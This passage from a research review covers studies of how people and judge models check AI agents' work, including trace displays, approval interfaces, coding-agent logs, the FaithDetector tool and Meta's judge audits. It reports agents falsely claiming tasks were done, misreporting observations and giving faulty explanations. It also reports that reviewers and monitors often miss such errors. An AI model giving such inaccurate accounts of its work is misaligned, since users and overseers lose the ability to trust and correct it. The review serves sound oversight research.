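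The two papers largely agree, and Fok and Weld cite the maze experiments as evidence. But Vasconcelos and colleagues show that people need a reason to make the effort of checking as well as the ability to check, since they could have checked the written directions too. This may explain why adding ChatGPT's explanation to the Wikipedia passages did not help in the study by Si and colleagues, where people still had to read the passages to check the explanation.

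Mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer had a visible fault. An agent's false report may have no visible fault, so the explanation has to point the reader to independent evidence, such as the payment record.

### Reading the trace of a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent shows users part of its trajectory, called the trace, which contains its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

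In the first study, participants used the agent for everyday tasks and could correct it as it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

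Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary in the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed, such as that a museum member would not bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
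|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each summary also came with different tasks, so the checklist may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they would have done the same thing. But a sensible plan can fail at any step. "Find the order, cancel it, refund the card" is the right plan for the refund even if the last step never happened. Other participants trusted an answer because they saw supporting evidence, but didn't check whether the evidence supported every part of the answer.

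In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked a checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace.

The published averages imply that people caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary trace, 13 of 24 in each case. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The study is too small to rule out a moderate improvement in error detection.

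One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. The checklist made that account easier to read but added no independent evidence. Participants could also use a web browser with either display, and many redid part of the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

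### Evidence that the agent did not write

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested displays built from a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not alter. The study concerns approving actions in advance rather than reviewing finished work, but the reviewer has a similar problem. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asks permission to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The auditor is an allowed recipient, but the agent built the file from the full invoice data several steps earlier.

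Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They used one of four displays, with 20 people per display:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
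| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last display, the summary showed that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, with links to the relevant log entries. The summary did not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the request with the user's instructions.

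Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The gain from the last step, from the log to the summary, is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the effect could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Reviewers also decided faster with the summary than with the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.

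Unsafe requests remained hard to spot when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests, whether they had the log or the summary. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

The participants also saw only accurate summaries. In a separate test, the monitoring program that would supply the summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The study does not show how reviewers would behave if a summary left out a violation. The results with ChatGPT's wrong explanations suggest that these reviewers might miss the violation more often than people who had only the log.

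### Faulty code that passes its tests

A failed test can also direct a reviewer's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs were correct, some contained a defect that the checks did not detect, and some visibly failed the checks. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and computer actions, and compared these measurements with whether each participant found the defects.

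Participants easily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never tried an input that would have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Activity was therefore a poor sign of careful review, because a person could run the program and look through the code without testing the part that was wrong.

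*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept changes to code. Developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex, and labelling the code as written by a person or an AI had no clear effect. However, Tang and colleagues studied 28 people repairing code and found that telling them a language model had written it led to more checking and better performance in some respects. Labelling code as AI-written may help people who have to repair it more than people who only accept or reject it.

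### Checking an agent while it works

A person who watches an agent live can stop an error before it spreads, but she has to follow both the agent's text and its actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Supervision helped them avoid some manipulations, sometimes without noticing them, but it also took more mental effort and narrowed their attention. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

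Checking an agent's work at selected points may be easier than checking it only at the end. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming intermediate steps reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Confirming steps probably saves time because people can catch an early mistake before it spoils the later steps, but they have to notice it when the agent pauses.

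Involving people more in an agent's work does not guarantee that they will check it well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving people in the agent's planning did not help them trust it appropriately. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes another comparison, in which the method of oversight had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they could correct them.

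### What to show a reviewer

The evidence supports justifications that point to a specific, independent record and make it easy to check. For the refund, the reviewer would see the customer's request next to the payment record, with the amount and the card highlighted. A polished account of the agent's steps is riskier, because it can make a reviewer more confident without helping her find errors. The evidence is stronger for independent records than for any particular layout, since Hossain and colleagues found a large difference when they added facts and an uncertain one when they reorganised them.

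It is less clear how well this works for long runs. The longest scenarios in that study had 12 steps, while a coding agent may take hundreds. A short summary would have to leave out most of the steps, and reviewers already had trouble with violations that depended on several earlier ones. A judge agent could collect the relevant records, but the reviewer would then depend on it to choose the right ones. Neither Hossain's team nor Grunde-McLaughlin's tested this or gave reviewers a confidence score for the run.

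Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. Half of the requests in the approval study were unsafe, and half or more of the answers in the last two browser studies were wrong. If only 2% of a shop's refunds were wrong, an employee might see dozens of correct ones in a row and start approving them without checking. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described doing this after seeing an AI do good work. A company could measure the effect by occasionally adding runs with known errors to the employee's normal queue and comparing how many errors she catches with different displays.

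## Records of real use and surveys of practice

In the review experiments, researchers chose the tasks and often planted the errors. Developers' conversations with coding agents contain errors from ordinary work, but most of the errors on record are there because somebody noticed them and objected.

### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, and others used one from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. A second pass removed almost half of them because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged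 93% to be genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming too early that something was finished or working. Only breaking instructions (38.33%) and misreading requests (26.95%) were more common. This is a share of recorded objections, so it doesn't measure how many work reports are false. False claims that developers missed, or fixed without objecting, aren't counted.

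The share of episodes involving misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes of all kinds per developer message fell. The rise in share is weak evidence that agents' reports became less honest, because when the researchers analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, neither rise was statistically significant. Command-line sessions made up a larger share of the later data, and misreporting accounted for more of their episodes (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in editors), so the shift towards command-line sessions could explain much of the overall rise.

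Command-line sessions also had far fewer episodes per developer message, 0.051 compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 1.4 objections to false reports per 100 messages on the command line and 2.7 in editors. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints on the command line, but developers there objected to it less often per message, though they may also have handed over more work in each message.

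Only 1,504 episodes had a resolution recorded in the log. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. This gap is partly due to the method, which counted an episode only if a developer had objected.

### What the false claims were about

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 of the misreporting episodes that Tang's team had found. They worked with SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions that also supplied part of Tang's data, so the two studies are not independent. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. After comparing the claims with the trajectories, they could classify 339 of them:

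| Type of unfaithful claim | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent says all changes are in place, but part of the page still has the old text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 open to-do items when there are ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent names one component as the cause of silent audio without isolating it |
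| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent edits one part of the interface and credits the change to another |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types.

Agents often made these claims after doing real work. In one session, an agent merged changes for a pull request, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and wrote "Done". But the pull request came from a contributor's copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch of the main copy. The user found out because the pull request still showed conflicts. The tests checked only the code, so they could not have revealed that the agent had pushed it to the wrong place.

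In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an earlier version of the service. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. A judge agent that checked only whether the service was up would have accepted the report. It would also have needed to compare the version number to catch the error.

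In 56 of the overstated claims, the agent treated a limited check as proof of something larger. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should give the conditions of each check and list what remains unchecked. Here, the agent would have reported that the plugin had started with the stand-in and that nobody had tried it in the real program.

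The 69.3% figure covers only claims that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users soon notice a missing feature when they try to use it, but they may never discover that a technical explanation was wrong. Overstated success could therefore be a smaller share of all unfaithful claims. The researchers also left 56 admitted claims unclassified because they could not tell from the records what had happened.

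### What a challenged claim costs

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

These times cover the model's responses and its tools, but not the time between the agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user may have been reading, testing or doing something else. They therefore miss much of the user's time and effort. But the follow-up also includes work that the task needed anyway, such as pushing the merged changes to the right place. An honest report would have saved the user from discovering the problem, but somebody would still have had to fix it.

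Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The figure was still 31% after the researchers removed each user's first challenge. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at broken software, since the researchers did not match the comparison sessions for whether the work had failed.

### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

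To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each, whether or not anyone had complained about it. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 42%.

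This differs from the share of tasks that failed, because the 162 include a report with one wrong count in an otherwise accurate summary, and a report can misdescribe work that succeeded. The published counts imply that the 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims contained over two-thirds of all the unfaithful claims.

The true rate in SWE-chat may be somewhat higher. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful if they could not settle it from the records, and their sample excluded sessions they had already used to develop the study, which may have included many known false reports. SWE-chat covers early adopters working on public projects, so the rate in company projects could be very different.

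Developers seem to leave many unfaithful claims unchallenged. If the 1,221 objections all came from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in Tang's data, at most 21% of those sessions contained one, but 37% of sessions in the random sample had an unfaithful claim in a single report. Some of the unchallenged claims were probably too minor to mention, but there is no way to tell from the logs how many the developers missed.

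### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check work reports. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but nothing that happened later. It then:

1. picks out the claims that the records could support or contradict;
2. compares each claim with the relevant records, looking for the four types of error in the table above;
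3. labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and returns the evidence and a reason.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with a plain request to the same model. The model had the same report and trajectory, and they asked it only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
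| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |

Precision here is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The improvement in macro-F1 is plausibly between 9.7 and 15.5 points.

These rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector flagged 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain request flagged 289 and raised 78. If unflagged claims count as accepted, the false acceptance rate was 13% for FaithDetector and 40% for the plain request. The test can't show how much of the gain came from going through every claim and how much from the list of error types. A model asked whether it can find any problems might also reasonably stop after finding a few.

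In one report, an agent said it had built a list with infinite scrolling, but the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the plain request missed. In another, an agent said that installing some packages had created a particular file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and a successful installation normally creates it. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. A stricter annotator might have agreed with FaithDetector, so the scores depend on how much the annotators are willing to infer.

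FaithDetector's results on false successes look far better than those of Advani's judges. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of the models Advani tested, which may explain some of the gap, but the tests also differ. Advani's labels came from the benchmarks' own checks of the end state, while Yang's annotators worked from the same trajectories as the detector. Yang's test also left out claims that the available records could not settle. The 93.06% therefore measures how well FaithDetector reads adequate records, and is weak evidence of how well it catches false claims when the evidence lies outside the trajectory. For example, if a website shows a forged confirmation, the trajectory supports the agent's false report, and FaithDetector would probably accept it.

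The same researchers created FaithDetector, the error types and the labels, and they acknowledge that the labels may share the detector's errors. Independent annotators could test this. About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If only 2% were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

### Complaints about delegated work

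Public complaints cover more people than SWE-chat but are a poor measure of how often a problem occurs. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents and language models from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in ways the user had not expected. They excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable of the task.

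Misrepresentation accounted for 17.3% of the descriptions, including 10.3% in which the agent misreported its own actions. In one post, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that it had not properly updated one of them. Users complained more often about agents that kept running without making progress, wasted resources or stopped too early (29.0%), and about agents that ignored instructions or plans (26.8%).

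The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios and asked whether they had encountered each kind of failure. The number of Reddit complaints about a failure had almost no relationship to the share of participants who had encountered it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Excessive flattery or apology was the clearest example of a failure that people encounter but don't recall unprompted. Of the 16 participants who rated it, 13 had encountered it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. The 17.3% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents misrepresent their work.

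Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. The failures they rated both serious and hard to notice included false accounts of an agent's actions. If they are right, complaints will undercount these failures in particular. But the ratings are opinions about short scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. One participant described reviewing code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

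### An audit of judges already in use

A company can also use a judge for a long time without knowing how poorly the judge performs. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates agents that answer customers on behalf of other businesses. Each judge model answers one narrow question, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the business's procedure. Fixed rules then combine the answers into a verdict on the whole conversation. The judges also have the business's information, because the same answer about delivery times can be right for one shop and wrong for another.

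Auditors scored the panel of judges by taking the share of problem conversations it flagged and subtracting the share of sound ones it flagged. This score is t − f in the Rogan–Gladen formula, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the verdicts carry no information. The panel had been in use for more than a year, and every measure of its individual parts had looked acceptable, but at the first audit it scored −0.022 on whether the agent itself was at fault. With a score that close to zero, no statistical correction could have recovered the agent's true failure rate.

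Repeated audits and revisions raised the score to 0.55. The score for whether the business had failed to supply the necessary information rose from 0.30 to 0.69. The human comparison scored 0.61 on the first question, slightly above the judges, and 0.55 on the second, below them. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Meta also changed the judges, guidelines and reviewer training over the same period, so the results can't show which change helped.

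Meta also combined judges with people. A judge and a reviewer each decided independently whether the agent had completed the customer's task. When they disagreed, a second reviewer saw both verdicts and the judge's reasoning and made the decision. The published figures for two agents imply roughly these false acceptance (FA) and false rejection (FR) rates:

| Who decides | Agent A: FA | FR | Agent B: FA | FR |
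|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 13% | 46% | 22% | 31% |
| Person alone | 35% | 27% | 16% | 49% |
| Judge and people combined | 15% | 23% | 14% | 29% |

For Agent A, the person accepted far more failures than the judge did, while for Agent B the judge accepted somewhat more. The combination had the highest overall accuracy for both agents. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as about 78 and 120 conversations, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The second reviewers were also chosen for quality, so part of the gain may come from them rather than the judge.

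Human review needed auditing too. On one product, reviewers had been finding only 24% of the cases where a business had not supplied enough information. After an investigation, they found 81%. Late in the record, the auditors stopped disagreeing with the reviewers on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. This is sensible, because auditors who never disagree may no longer be checking independently.

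### What practitioners say they use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Only 31 of these respondents answered the question about evaluation, which allowed more than one answer:

| Method | Respondents (of 31) | Share | Plausible range |
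|---|---|---|---|
| People check the work | 23 | 74% | 57–86% |
| A language model judges it | 16 | 52% | 35–68% |
| Fixed rules check it | 13 | 42% | 26–59% |
| Both people and a model | 12 | 39% | 24–56% |

Three-quarters of the respondents who used a model as a judge also used human evaluation, and only four did not. The survey has too few answers to establish whether judges are more common than fixed rules. The paper also says that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the counts show only how many respondents use it.

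The sample probably isn't typical. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, an online course and events about agents, and some companies would not have allowed their staff to take part. Every question was optional, so respondents with more organised evaluation may have been more likely to answer this one.

The interviews show more clearly how teams combine the methods. Every interviewed team that used a judge paired it with human review. In two examples, the judge gave each response a confidence score, experts reviewed the low-scoring ones, and the team also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring. Coding teams could compile and test the work, but an insurance team might learn of an error only after a financial loss or a delay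 in approving a patient's treatment.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* gives similar figures, with 59.8% using human review and 53.3% using language-model judges. LangChain sells software for building and evaluating agents, so its respondents may be more likely than others to use such tools. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which covers language-model products in general, found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on expert assessment, user feedback and their own intuition.

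### Where practice falls short of the records

These surveys record which methods teams use, but the field records suggest that the evidence a reviewer examines matters at least as much. "Human review" could mean opening the pull request to check whether the changes are there or reading a message that says "Done", and the surveys count both the same way. Like Tang's logs and the Reddit posts, user feedback reveals only the failures that users notice and report.

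Fixed rules may also be useful more often than the 42% suggests. Pan and colleagues attribute the preference for people and models to work such as customer support and human resources, where simple rules can't judge the quality of an answer. But a program can check individual facts in such work. In the two coding cases from SWE-chat, one program could have checked whether the pull request contained the new commit, and another could have compared the running version with the fix. Neither case needed a complete automated test of the task. A reviewer could then have spent her time on the questions that need judgment.

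Many teams in Pan and colleagues' survey limit the damage from an undetected error by keeping runs short. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Human review is more practical for runs this short than for a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps. The survey ended in 2025, so teams may since have allowed longer runs.

Pairing a judge with human review is sensible, but it can hide how badly the judge is doing. At Meta, the people in the process had been compensating for a panel whose verdicts on one question were no better than chance. Reviewing only low-confidence cases would not reveal such a problem, because reviewers would never see the judge's confident mistakes. Some of Pan's teams randomly check high-scoring outputs, which can reveal the problem if the reviewer reaches a verdict before seeing the judge's.
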